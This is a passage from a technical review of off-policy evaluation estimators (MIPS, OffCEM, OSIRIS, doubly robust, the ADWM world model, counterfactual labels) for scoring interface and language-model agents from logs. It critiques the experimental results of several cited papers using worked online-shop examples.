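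MIPS estimate = (1/n) · Σ [π(g|x) / μ(g|x)] · r

Here g is the group that contains the recorded action, π(g|x) is the target policy's total probability of choosing from that group, and μ(g|x) is the logging policy's. The general version replaces the group with an *embedding*, a list of features such as a product's category and price.

The estimator is unbiased under two assumptions:

- The logging policy sometimes chooses from every group that the target policy might choose from. It doesn't have to try every action in the group.
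- The action affects the reward only through its group, so swapping one member for another makes no difference. Saito and Joachims call this *no direct effect*.

The first assumption is easier to meet than ordinary support. The second is an extra requirement, and Saito and Joachims acknowledge that it is hard to verify from a log.

In simulated logs of 10,000 records, the features fully determined the expected reward. The mean squared error of IPS on these logs was 1.38 times that of MIPS with 10 possible actions and 12.38 times with 5,000.

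In another simulation, they described each action by 20 features and then hid some of them from the estimator. This broke the second assumption, but the error was lowest with four features hidden. Using fewer features makes the groups larger and the weights smaller, which reduces variance, and up to a point this reduction outweighs the added bias.

The same trade-off appeared in real data from an online fashion shop with 240 items. Saito and Joachims estimated the click rate of another system from 100,000 records of a period when the shop chose items at random. MIPS was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of 150 resampled logs, but only when a selection procedure dropped some of the features. With all the features, it did about as well as IPS.

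### When the suggestion adds a filter

Now suppose the suggestion reads "printer paper in Photo" and searches only for photo paper. The right paper appears 10% of the time after someone taps the suggestion, and still 70% of the time after either of the other two actions. How often the right paper appears now depends on which action in the group was taken.

The table compares the original agent with one that taps the suggestion 90% of the time, the button 8% and Enter 2%. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error with 1,000 records.

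| | Mostly presses Enter | Mostly taps the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 68.8% | 16.0% |
| Average group estimate | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Typical error of the group estimate | 3.9 points | 49.2 points |
| Typical error of IPS | 16.7 points | 3.2 points |

For the first agent, the group estimate is still the better choice until IPS has about 21,000 records. For the second agent, the group estimate is useless, and more data won't improve it. The group estimate also can't rank the two agents, because any agent that always submits the search gets the same score. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) describes a similar limitation of training a system with MIPS, which treats every action in the best group as equally valid.

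Saito and Joachims derive the size of the bias. For each pair of actions a and b in a group, it contains the term

μ(a|g) · μ(b|g) · [q(a) − q(b)] · [w(b) − w(a)]

where μ(a|g) is the share of the group's logged choices that were a, q is an action's expected reward, and w is its ordinary importance weight. Adding up the pairs and averaging over the log gives −3.6 points for the first agent and +49.2 for the second. The bias disappears if all the members have the same expected reward, or if the agent chooses among them in the same proportions as people do.

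The bias can be large even when people nearly always choose the same member, which makes the first two factors small, because the weight of a rare action grows as its share shrinks. If nobody in the log had tapped the filtered suggestion, the group estimate for the second agent would be 70%, even further from the true 16%. One-path recordings have this problem at every step where an agent prefers an unrecorded member of the group.

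### Estimating the differences within a group

An evaluator can keep the small group weights and use a model to predict how the members differ. Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, call their version OffCEM. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but with group weights:

OffCEM estimate = (1/n) · Σ { [π(g|x) / μ(g|x)] · [r − f(x, a)] + f(x, π) }

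Here f(x, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and f(x, π) is the average prediction for the target policy's choices. The predictions only need to be accurate about the differences in reward between actions in the same group, a condition called *local correctness*.

Suppose the model predicts success rates of 90% for the button and Enter and 30% for the suggestion. All three predictions are 20 points too high, but the differences between them are correct. For the agent that mostly taps the suggestion, the average prediction is 36%. The recorded results are on average 20 points below their predictions, so subtracting 20 points gives an estimate of 16%, which is correct. If the model predicted no difference between the three actions, the estimate would go back to 65.2%.

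In simulations with 3,000 records, OffCEM's mean squared error was 77% of IPS's when there were 200 actions and 8% when there were 4,000. These conditions favoured OffCEM, because the researchers had generated the rewards from clusters that were also recorded in the log.

They also adapted two text-labelling datasets, with 3,956 and 30,938 possible labels, and randomly assigned the labels to 100 groups. OffCEM still had a lower error than IPS, the doubly robust estimator and a reward model alone. Even weighting by the random groups without a correction had a lower error than those three methods. A lower error may therefore only mean that the ordinary weights were very noisy, and is not evidence that the members of a group are interchangeable.

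Other researchers choose the groups more carefully. *Offline Policy Evaluation in Large Action Spaces via Outcome-Oriented Action Grouping* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to estimate how similar the effects of different actions are, then merges the most similar ones. With enough records, this approach could separate the filtered suggestion from the button even if the two looked alike. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* (Sachdeva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) smooths over similar actions, and the amount of smoothing controls the balance between bias and variance. The result depends on how similarity is defined. Defining it by distance on the screen, for example, would pool "Add to basket" with "Subscribe".

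### Duplicates and substitutes in recommender evaluation

Recommender evaluation offers few rules for deciding which choices are equivalent, because researchers rarely label duplicate or substitute products as equivalent. The usual test hides the next product a customer chose and gives credit only for finding that exact product.

Tu, Liu and Sun (2026) call this "substitute blindness" in *Revisiting Generative vs. Dense Retrieval*. In their Amazon toy data, the median target shared its narrowest category with 157 alternatives in the 2014 catalogue and 1,046 in the 2023 catalogue. Not all of these are substitutes, since a category can contain very different toys.

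Tu and colleagues compared a system that searches for products similar to a customer's history with one that generates product codes. Under exact matching, the first system led by 4.5 percentage points. When they also gave credit for products that Amazon customers bought together with the target, the second led by 1.8 points. But giving the same amount of credit to random products shifted the gap at least as much, so the reversal is not evidence that the second system finds better substitutes. Products that people buy together may also be complements, like a printer and paper, rather than substitutes.

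The data-preparation literature shows the same gap. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) surveys 517 papers. Its taxonomy of changes to interaction logs includes merging repeated events between one user and one item, but not merging different items that are equivalent. The survey may miss some cases because it covers data processing rather than scoring rules, and because 39% of the papers didn't clearly describe their processing.

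The exceptions are partial:

- McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews 2023* usually gives different colours, styles and sizes of a product the same parent ID. This follows the shop's catalogue, and a customer who needs A4 paper can't use A3.
- *CALRec* (2024) keeps products with identical descriptions but different IDs separate. When the target ties with another product, it reports one score with the target ranked first and another with it ranked last.
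- *A Line in the Sand* (2018) describes a music recommendation contest that gave partial credit for the right artist with the wrong track. The scoring formula in *Artist-driven layering and user's behaviour impact on recommendations in a playlist continuation* (2020) gives artist matches a quarter of the weight of track matches.
- *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation* (2025) adds a measure of similarity between books because the exact-match scores were very low.

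Most of these methods give credit for similarity, which doesn't guarantee equivalence. Another song by the same artist may suit a playlist, but a button that resembles the right one may do something else.

### Taps, controls and reordered steps

Interface benchmarks already group actions in effect. If every recorded reward is 1 and people always choose from the accepted group, the MIPS formula gives the share of steps at which the agent chooses any accepted action, which is essentially AgentNetBench's main score. It is much more reasonable to assume that people always choose an accepted action than that they always choose the recorded one. But the score is also valid only if the accepted actions are equally likely to lead to success, which is more plausible for some groups than for others.

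Taps at different points on one button are the safest actions to group. The software normally responds in the same way to all of them, so an evaluator can replace thousands of coordinates with one target. The exact point matters for some elements, such as sliders, maps and text fields. It can also matter on a product card, which may contain a smaller button that saves the item to a list.

Different controls with the same apparent effect need more checking. Pressing Enter may submit a search in one field but start a new line in another, and choosing a suggestion may add a filter, so the grouping has to depend on the state. OffCEM allows this because its grouping function takes both the situation and the action as inputs.

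Reordered steps are the most doubtful group because the two orders pass through different states. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) includes a shopping workflow in which an agent can select a colour and a size in either order before it taps "Buy Now". If the evaluator groups both selections at each of the two steps, an agent that selects the colour twice also gets full credit without choosing a size. With three options and three steps, this grouping accepts 27 sequences, but only six set every option.

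The evaluator can avoid this by tracking which options the agent has already set. The two orders may still produce different results if, for example, choosing a size resets the colour. Checking this requires trying both orders in the app.

### Leaving steps out of the weight

If the order doesn't matter, the evaluator can also leave the first choice out of the weight. This can make a big difference in a long task, where the step weights multiply. For example, four harmless habits, each with a weight of 45, give a run a weight of about 4.1 million.

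*State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls a state *irrelevant* if the expected later reward is the same whichever action the agent takes there. Its estimator, OSIRIS, gives every irrelevant state a weight of 1, which is the same as putting all the actions available in that state into one group. This condition is stricter than the search example needs. Even if the three ways of submitting the search were equivalent, the state would be relevant because the agent could also clear the search field or leave the shop.

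OSIRIS remains unbiased if it leaves out only irrelevant states, but leaving out a relevant one can bias the estimate. To identify irrelevant states, Shen and colleagues divide the recorded visits to each state into two groups, according to whether the target policy was more likely than the logging policy to take the recorded action. They then use a statistical test to compare the weighted later rewards of the two groups, and treat the state as irrelevant unless the test finds a difference.

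The experiments test the method on two small grid worlds and two standard control problems. The table gives the root mean squared error, in each task's own reward units. The self-normalised versions correspond to SNIPS.

| Task | Ordinary weights | OSIRIS | Self-normalised weights | Self-normalised OSIRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with much wandering | 6.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Grid with little wandering | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
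| Balancing a pole | 10,211 | 3,986 | 1,086 | 809 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 771 | 55.3 | 24.1 | 25.7 |

OSIRIS greatly improved on ordinary weights in three of the four tasks. When both methods were self-normalised, OSIRIS did better in two tasks and worse in two. Shen and colleagues expected no gain in the grid with little wandering, where the runs vary less in length. In the other grid, OSIRIS's estimates averaged 1.3, while the true value was about 4.3. Its error was lower than that of ordinary weights because its estimates varied less, not because they were closer on average.

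Wandering in these grids only makes a run longer, but an interface agent with a step limit may fail because it scrolled back and forth too often. An evaluator therefore can't assume that such steps are irrelevant.

The test also needs many visits to the same state. With few visits, it can miss a choice that matters, and the estimate moves towards the logging policy's average result. A benchmark with one recording per task usually has only one visit to each state, so the test has nothing to compare. Every state then counts as irrelevant by default, every weight is 1, and every agent's estimated success rate is that of the recordings, 100%.

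## Off-policy estimators on multi-step language agents: the ADWM experiments

To estimate how often an agent would finish a whole task, an evaluator has to weight complete runs instead of single choices. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can become very large or very small within a few steps. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the standard estimators on language agents in four text environments, along with their own method, ADWM, which simulates the agent's runs. The standard estimators mostly failed to rank the tested policies by true performance, and ADWM did much better. But the test was easy, because ranking most of these policies by how rarely they acted at random would have worked even better than ADWM.

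### How weights grow with the length of a task

For a run with H steps, the weight is

W = [π(a₁|h₁) / μ(a₁|h₁)] × … × [π(a_H|h_H) / μ(a_H|h_H)]

where h is the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done before it chooses the action a. The IPS estimate is the average of W times the reward over all recorded runs. The formula leaves out the app's own behaviour. An app responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so those probabilities cancel.

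Suppose every step of a ten-step task can be done in two valid ways, A and B. The people in the log choose A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, and a new agent does the reverse. The step weight is 3 for A and 1/3 for B. A run that uses A at every step has a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, but only about one recorded run in a million does this.

The *effective sample size* expresses the damage as a number of equally weighted runs:

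ESS = (ΣW)² / ΣW²

It equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single run dominates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use it to monitor language models during training, and found that a collapse in the effective sample size came before a collapse in performance. For the two-way task, the theoretical values are:

| Steps | Largest weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
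|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,286 |
| 5 | 243 | 145 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2 |

An evaluator who calculated the last figure from an actual log would usually get about 25, because the log would contain none of the runs with the largest weights. So a low effective sample size is a good warning, but a higher one doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

The problem can be worse with real data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies for stroke patients using data from 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 93.6, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

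When an agent always gives the same answer to the same screen, one action that differs from the recording gives the whole run a weight of zero, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. If such an agent has a 60% chance of matching the log at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.6% of ten-step runs get a nonzero weight. Evaluators often "soften" the agent by treating it as if it sometimes acted at random. This keeps more runs, but the estimate is for a slightly different agent.

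### Estimators for sequences

*Per-decision* weighting multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step, since later choices can't change an earlier reward. This often helps when rewards arrive during the run. When the only reward comes at the end, as in most interface tasks, it gives the same result as weighting the whole run. It can also increase the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example in which it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24.

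They also analysed weights based on how often each policy reaches a state by any route. These weights can grow much more slowly, but only if different routes meet in the same state. A language agent's state normally includes its history, so no two routes meet and the weight is the same long product as before.

If one run has nearly all the weight, the self-normalised estimate is close to that run's reward, whatever happened in the others.

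*Fitted Q evaluation*, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, uses predictions instead of weights. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) sets out the procedure, which works backwards:

1. Train a model to predict the reward at the last step from the state and the action.
2. For the step before, take the recorded reward and add the predicted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the target policy would take there. Train a model to predict this total.
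3. Repeat until the first step. The estimate is the average prediction for the target policy's first actions.

This can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, so it relies on the same assumption as merging screens in a task graph. If the model can't distinguish a product page set to deliver to the user's home from one set to deliver to the office, it predicts the same value for "Buy now" on both.

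Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Starting at the end of each recorded run, they calculate

estimate from step t = V̂(s) + w · [r + estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(s, a)]

Here w is the weight of that one step, Q̂ is the predicted value of the recorded action, and V̂ is the average prediction for the target policy's choices. In a simulated driving problem with up to 100 steps, this estimator had lower errors than weighting alone for all four target policies. That problem had only three actions and a state of two numbers, and the logging policy chose actions uniformly at random.

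Jiang and Li also prove a limit for problems in which the state is the whole history and the reward comes at the end. Even with perfect predictions, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least a sum of squared weights, each multiplied by the uncertainty about how the environment will respond. This limit is less of a problem for interface tasks, because most of the sum is zero in an app that always responds to an action in the same way. But the errors in Q̂ remain, and the weights multiply those too.

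### When actions are made of text

A language agent writes text, and other software turns that text into an action. Many texts lead to the same click, because the agent may word its reasoning differently or name a point a few pixels away. The true propensity of the click is the total probability of all these texts. Nobody can list them all, so Liu and colleagues used the probability of one standard wording instead.

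In one of their logs from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." although it was already there. The collection program replaced this invalid command with a valid one that shared two of its words, "go to cabinet 1", and recorded that as the action. The probability that the model would write the cabinet command has little to do with why the program carried it out.

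The problem is worse when the weight includes the agent's reasoning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained agent with its base model. The base model gave fairly similar likelihoods to its own actions and the trained agent's. But over a complete successful run by the trained agent, with the reasoning included, the log of the likelihood ratio reached about 228, a weight of about 10⁹⁹.

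The figure was 26 for the base model's successful runs, which are the ones an evaluator would have in the log. This corresponds to a weight of about 200 billion. Correct weights average 1, so one this large should turn up in at most one run in 200 billion. The base model probably didn't sample its text with the probabilities used in the calculation. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the text is, change the probabilities a model samples with.

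Often the evaluator has no probabilities. Many companies don't release them for their closed models, and human demonstrators have none to record. Some developers make their agents always choose the most likely text, so the log lacks support in the same way as a one-path recording. Liu and colleagues collected their logs this way, and the only variety came from two versions of the prompt and, in some tests, several models.

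### A simulator that the agent can act in

ADWM replaces weighting with a *world model*, a program trained on the log to predict how the environment responds to actions. In WebShop, a text-based online shop, the model would simulate a purchase as follows.

1. An encoder turns the text of a starting page from the log into 64 numbers.
2. An adapter turns these numbers into eight vectors that the agent's language model can take as input in place of the page. The agent writes an action.
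3. The software converts the text into a valid action. If the evaluator is testing a partly random policy, it sometimes substitutes a random one.
4. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce 64 numbers for the next page. The action guides this process, and so does an estimate of how probable the agent's later actions would be.
5. Two further parts of the model predict the score and whether the task has ended. The process repeats for at most 30 steps.

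The estimate is the average score over 32 simulated runs, or 64 in one ALFWorld test. The diffusion model produces each page as a whole, so one wrong word can't cause errors in the rest of that page, the way it can when a model writes word by word. Mistakes can still carry over to later pages.

The agent never reads an actual page during these runs. Liu and colleagues tested the adapter by checking whether its output was closer to the right page than to seven others. For WebShop, the right page was the closest about 10% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance. An agent in the simulated shop may therefore have trouble distinguishing similar products, such as A4 and A3 paper.

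The simulator also groups actions into categories, sometimes very broad ones. For HotpotQA, in which agents answer questions by looking up articles, it has only four: search, look up, finish and unknown. It therefore does not distinguish a search for the right article from a search for an irrelevant one, which can hide the difference between a good agent and a bad one.

The derivation for the last part of step 4 is flawed. It multiplies the probability of each logged run by the new agent's action probabilities but doesn't divide by the logging policy's, which are unknown. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that a perfect model of the log would give exactly the new agent's runs. If the old agent searched 90% of the time and opened the order history 10% of the time, and the new one does each half the time, the multiplication still gives 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50. *STITCH-OPE*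 (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025), a related method for continuous control problems, subtracts the logging policy's influence.

In ADWM the new agent still chooses its own actions, so the flaw affects only the simulated pages. The guidance favours pages that make the agent's later actions more probable, but a real shop doesn't adapt its pages to suit the agent. Yet removing the guidance reduced the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30, perhaps because the guidance compensates for other faults in the simulator.

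### The results

Liu and colleagues trained each simulator on 256 to 744 recorded runs, of which 3.5% to 12.5% succeeded. Unlike most interface recordings, these logs included many failures. The fourth environment was ScienceWorld, a set of text-based simulated science experiments.

In five of the six tests, they took one trained agent and made five policies from it by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The sixth combined two HotpotQA agents, for ten policies in all. They scored each policy by running it in the real environment for 64 to 128 episodes, then measured the rank correlation between these scores and the estimates. The last column of the table shows the correlation from simply ranking the policies by how few random actions they take.

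| Test | IPS | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | Fitted Q | ADWM | Fewest random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | −0.82 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
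| HotpotQA, two agents | −0.52 | 0.13 | −0.64 | 0.12 | 0.81 | – |
| Mean | −0.61 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.95 (first five) |

The weights are as unstable as the theory suggests. For policies with 50% random actions, the likelihood ratios of whole runs ranged over about 16 orders of magnitude on ScienceWorld and 30 on ALFWorld. Some doubly robust estimates reached 6 × 10²⁰ for scores that can't exceed 1. Self-normalised weighting gave high correlations, but Liu and colleagues attribute them to ties that arose when numbers became too small for the computer to store.

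These results show what an evaluator can expect from applying the standard estimators to ordinary agent logs. They are not a fair test of the estimators under good conditions, because the logs lacked support and the propensities came from one wording of each action. For fitted Q evaluation, Liu and colleagues couldn't get the agent's probability for every action, so they assumed that the agent always chose the action with the highest predicted value. As a result, the estimate barely depended on the agent, apart from the share of random actions.

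ADWM's mean of 0.82 is less impressive compared with the last column. In the first five tests, the true score nearly always fell as the share of random actions rose, so a method that ignored the agent could rank the policies well. Liu and colleagues noticed this with fitted Q evaluation, whose usual version scored about 0.9 in every test because its formula lowers the estimate in proportion to the random actions. They changed the method to remove this effect. ADWM also receives the share of random actions, but uses it to simulate those actions. On HotpotQA and WebShop, its ranking is exactly the one in the last column.

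A developer usually wants to choose between two competent agents. Only the sixth test includes more than one agent, and the share of random actions may explain much of its ranking too. ADWM's correlation in this test is 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.00. The intervals are even wider in the tests with only five policies. For the first ALFWorld agent, the interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00.

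The rankings also varied between repetitions of the simulation. For the second ALFWorld agent, five repetitions gave correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. The 0.80 in the table comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them. Liu and colleagues trained each simulator only once, so this spread does not include variation from training.

As predictions of success, the estimates are far too high:

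| ALFWorld policy | True success | ADWM estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, no random actions | 15% | 55% |
| First agent, all random | 0% | 54% |
| Second agent, no random actions | 25% | 79% |
| Second agent, all random | 0% | 78% |

The two fully random policies are identical, but simulators trained on different logs score them very differently. A developer comparing estimates across the two tests would prefer random actions in the second to a trained agent in the first. Part of the excess probably comes from the training data, in which Liu and colleagues repeated each successful run five times. Their published procedure also keeps the highest score predicted at any point in a simulated run, which would raise the estimates further.

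ADWM saved little or no time in these experiments. Five repetitions of the simulation took between 75 and 225 minutes per test, compared with 50 to 200 minutes for running the five policies in the real environment. ADWM would be more useful where real actions cost money or can't be undone. It needs access to the agent's internal calculations, so outsiders can't use it to evaluate a closed model. Since all four environments consist of text, the experiments provide no evidence about agents that work from screenshots.

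### Evaluating one turn at a time

An evaluator can avoid multiplying weights by evaluating only the next step. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a chatbot that gives advice based on data from wearable devices. They classified each reply by which tool it used, if any, and whether it was brief or detailed. This gives eight groups of replies, which keeps the weights manageable. They fitted models to estimate the propensities and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

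Using a tool in every turn had an estimated value of 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. These totals combine user ratings with automatic scores. On the automatic scores alone, never using a tool scored higher, at 0.328 compared with 0.229.

Results also differed between users in ways the averages don't show. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, constant tool use reduced both parts of the estimate. But only seven users rated the 280 turns, and at least one of the four user groups had no more than one person, so an apparent group effect may be an individual preference.

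Ozolcer and Bae claim to estimate only the value of individual turns, not of a whole conversation. If the coach always used tools, its users would ask different questions later, and the log contains only conversations produced by the old policy. A match score has the same limitation. Per-turn estimates suit choices whose effects end quickly, such as how to submit a search. They can't show whether an agent that opens the order history will find the right paper there.

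### Simulated phone screens

For interface agents, a simulator would have to produce screens instead of short texts. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models by using each generated screen as the starting point for the next step. Some write HTML, which a browser renders, and others generate images directly.

In the first part of the benchmark, the simulator starts from a real screen and receives the actions from one of 500 recorded phone tasks. The score is the share of recorded actions that can be carried out before the first failure. In the second part, a GPT-5.5 agent attempts 200 other tasks on the generated screens, and the score is the share of milestones it reaches in order. GPT-5.5 also judged the results. The table shows five of the models. The HTML models received up to three earlier screens and actions.

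| Simulator | Screens look usable (recorded tasks) | Recorded actions supported | Milestones reached by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.6 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Code2World | 96.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 94.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the screens looked usable, but the best simulator supported only about a sixth of the recorded actions, equivalent to two steps of a 12-step task. Some of these failures are probably unavoidable. If the recorded action is a tap on a particular brand of paper, for example, the simulator has no information that the real shop listed that brand. The models date from 2025 and 2026, and newer ones may do better.

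Fu and colleagues examined 200 failed runs from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. They attributed 42% to missing knowledge of how apps work, 33% to small errors that grew as the simulator reused its own screens, and 25% to lost context, such as a forgotten search or a saved item that disappeared. Evaluating single screens wouldn't reveal the errors that grew through reuse.

The agent got much further in the second part, partly because it could adapt to whatever appeared on the screen. GPT-5.5 was the simulator, agent and judge in this part, which may have helped its score. In the first part, which had no agent, it ranked behind both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT Image 2.

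More milestones don't necessarily mean a more accurate simulator, either. For evaluation, the agent should fail in the simulation whenever it would fail in the real app. If the agent mistakenly taps "Subscribe" and the simulator shows one box of paper in the basket instead of monthly deliveries, this would help the agent reach its milestones and hide the mistake. Fu and colleagues saved emulator snapshots of the real starting states for all 200 tasks, so they could run several agents in both the real and the simulated apps and check whether the success rates agree.

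## Filling the gaps with labels and targeted live runs

Evaluating interface agents offline is easier than evaluating a shop's home page. The shop can't find out afterwards whether a particular customer would have bought recycled paper if the page had offered it, because that depended on the customer, who has since left. An evaluator of interface agents can show a new agent a recorded screen and get its answer with one model call, and someone who knows the app can often tell what that answer would have done. The evaluator then lacks only the value of the answer, and can get it by paying for labels or doing a limited number of live runs.

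*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates the same two problems for language models. It proves that an evaluator can work out how well each model would do by replaying the models on stored inputs and running a small experiment that assigns models at random and scores their outputs. A large log of past use only makes the estimate more precise. The proof assumes that each model answers once, from an input that contains everything relevant to its answer. For an interface agent, the proof covers the next action on a recorded screen but not the screens that follow.

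### Labels for actions nobody took

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows how to combine a log with labels for actions the log doesn't contain. Tang and Wiens call these labels *counterfactual annotations*. Their main application was medicine, where an evaluator can't safely try a new treatment policy on patients but can ask doctors what would probably have happened under a different treatment.

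Adding these labels to the log as extra records biases the estimate, even if every label is right. Tang and Wiens show this with an example that also applies to the online shop. Suppose a benchmark has recorded two product pages that users visit equally often. The paper is in stock on the first page, where both "Add to basket" and "Buy again" work, and sold out on the second, where neither does. An agent that uses these buttons therefore succeeds half the time, whichever it chooses.

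The annotator tapped "Add to basket" on both pages. The new agent taps "Buy again" on the first page and "Add to basket" on the second. A labeller looks at the first page and correctly notes that "Buy again" would have worked. If the evaluator adds this label as a third record, "Buy again" makes up half the actions on the first page and gets an importance weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The agent never takes the recorded action on that page, so that record has a weight of 0. The estimated success rate is

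(0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 67%

The estimate is too high because the page with paper in stock now accounts for two of the three records instead of one of two. If the labeller had added four correct alternatives on that page, the estimate would have been 83%. More labels can make the estimate worse if they cluster on screens where tasks go well.

Tang and Wiens remove the bias by making all the records from one visit share a total weight of 1. Suppose the recorded action on the first page gets a share of w and the label gets 1 − w. These shares also replace the propensities, so the first page contributes

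w × (0/w) × 1 + (1 − w) × [1/(1 − w)] × 1 = 1

The second page still contributes 0, so the estimate is 50% for any w between 0 and 1.

If every alternative has a label and all the actions get equal shares, the estimate for a screen is the sum of the agent's probability of each action times that action's recorded or labelled value. This calculation doesn't need the annotator's propensities, which interface benchmarks don't record. With labels of 1 for valid actions and 0 for the rest, the result is AgentNetBench's main score.

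If an agent always gives the same answer on a screen, that screen needs only one label. But a new agent may need new labels wherever it answers differently. Labellers who see only one agent's answers may also get used to approving them. Tang and Wiens's labellers don't need to know which policy is being evaluated. An evaluator could keep some of that protection by mixing in other agents' answers and deliberate mistakes.

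The method doesn't correct wrong labels. If an action never occurs in the log, any error in its label becomes an error in the estimate. For example, if labellers wrongly approve "Subscribe", an agent that always taps it gets full marks, and more recordings of people tapping "Add to basket" won't change that.

### "Valid now" and "leads to success"

For a task with several steps, the label has to predict more than the immediate result. Tang and Wiens's method requires the expected final result if the agent takes the labelled action and then continues on its own. The calculation starts at the last step of a recorded run and works backwards. If the only reward comes at the end, the rule is

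value at step t = p(recorded action) × value at step t+1 + Σ p(alternative) × label

where p is the agent's probability of choosing that action.

Suppose that on the product page a new agent taps "Add to basket" 70% of the time, "Buy again" 20% and "Subscribe" 10%. The first two always lead to success and "Subscribe" never does, so the value at this step is 0.9. At the second step of the task, the agent searches for the paper 40% of the time and opens the order history 60% of the time. Searching leads reliably to the product page. Opening the order history is a valid action, but this agent then finds last month's paper and finishes the task only half the time. The estimate depends on what the labeller was asked about the order history:

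| Question | Label | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action valid now? | 1 | 96% |
| Would a competent person finish the task from here? | 0.95 | 93% |
| Would this agent finish the task from here? | 0.5 | 66% |

Only the last estimate is right. If another agent made the same choices but finished only 10% of its tasks from the order history, its true success rate would be 42%, and the first two estimates would still be 96% and 93%. An evaluator can reuse per-step validity labels like MobiBench's to answer the first question for any agent. Answering the last question requires labels specific to one agent, and a labeller would have to predict that agent's next several actions to provide them.

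Tang and Wiens acknowledge that such labels may be impossible to get. They therefore also tested labels that predict the result if the logging policy takes over after the labelled action, which is similar to asking what would happen if a competent person took over. They ran the test on 50 logs, each with 1,000 episodes from a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table gives the average results for estimating the value of several target policies. Accuracy is the share of policies that the method correctly classified as better or worse than the logging policy.

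| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting without labels | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Perfect labels added as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Reweighted labels, target policy continues | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Reweighted labels, logging policy continues | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same labels after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Adding perfect labels as extra records made the ranking nearly useless, so the bias in the two-page example can be serious in practice. With reweighting, even labels for the wrong question were much better than none. The correction in the last row estimates how much the two kinds of label differ, using a model of the patients built from the log. An interface benchmark with one recording per task would have very little data for such a model.

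These tests took all their labels from the simulator, so they don't show how well people can make such predictions. Random noise in the labels did little harm because it tends to average out, but errors that most labellers share, such as overlooking the same monthly subscription, won't.

### Letting a language model supply the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models to generate labels instead. They evaluated policies for giving hospital patients potassium or sodium through a drip. For each patient, they gave a model a summary of the patient's condition and a short extract from a medical reference work, and it predicted the patient's potassium or sodium blood level after a dose that the doctor hadn't given. A fixed formula converted the prediction into a reward, which was 1 if the level was in the normal range and lower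 otherwise. The researchers then trained a reward model on both the hospital records and these labels. They used it instead of importance weights because they didn't know the propensities.

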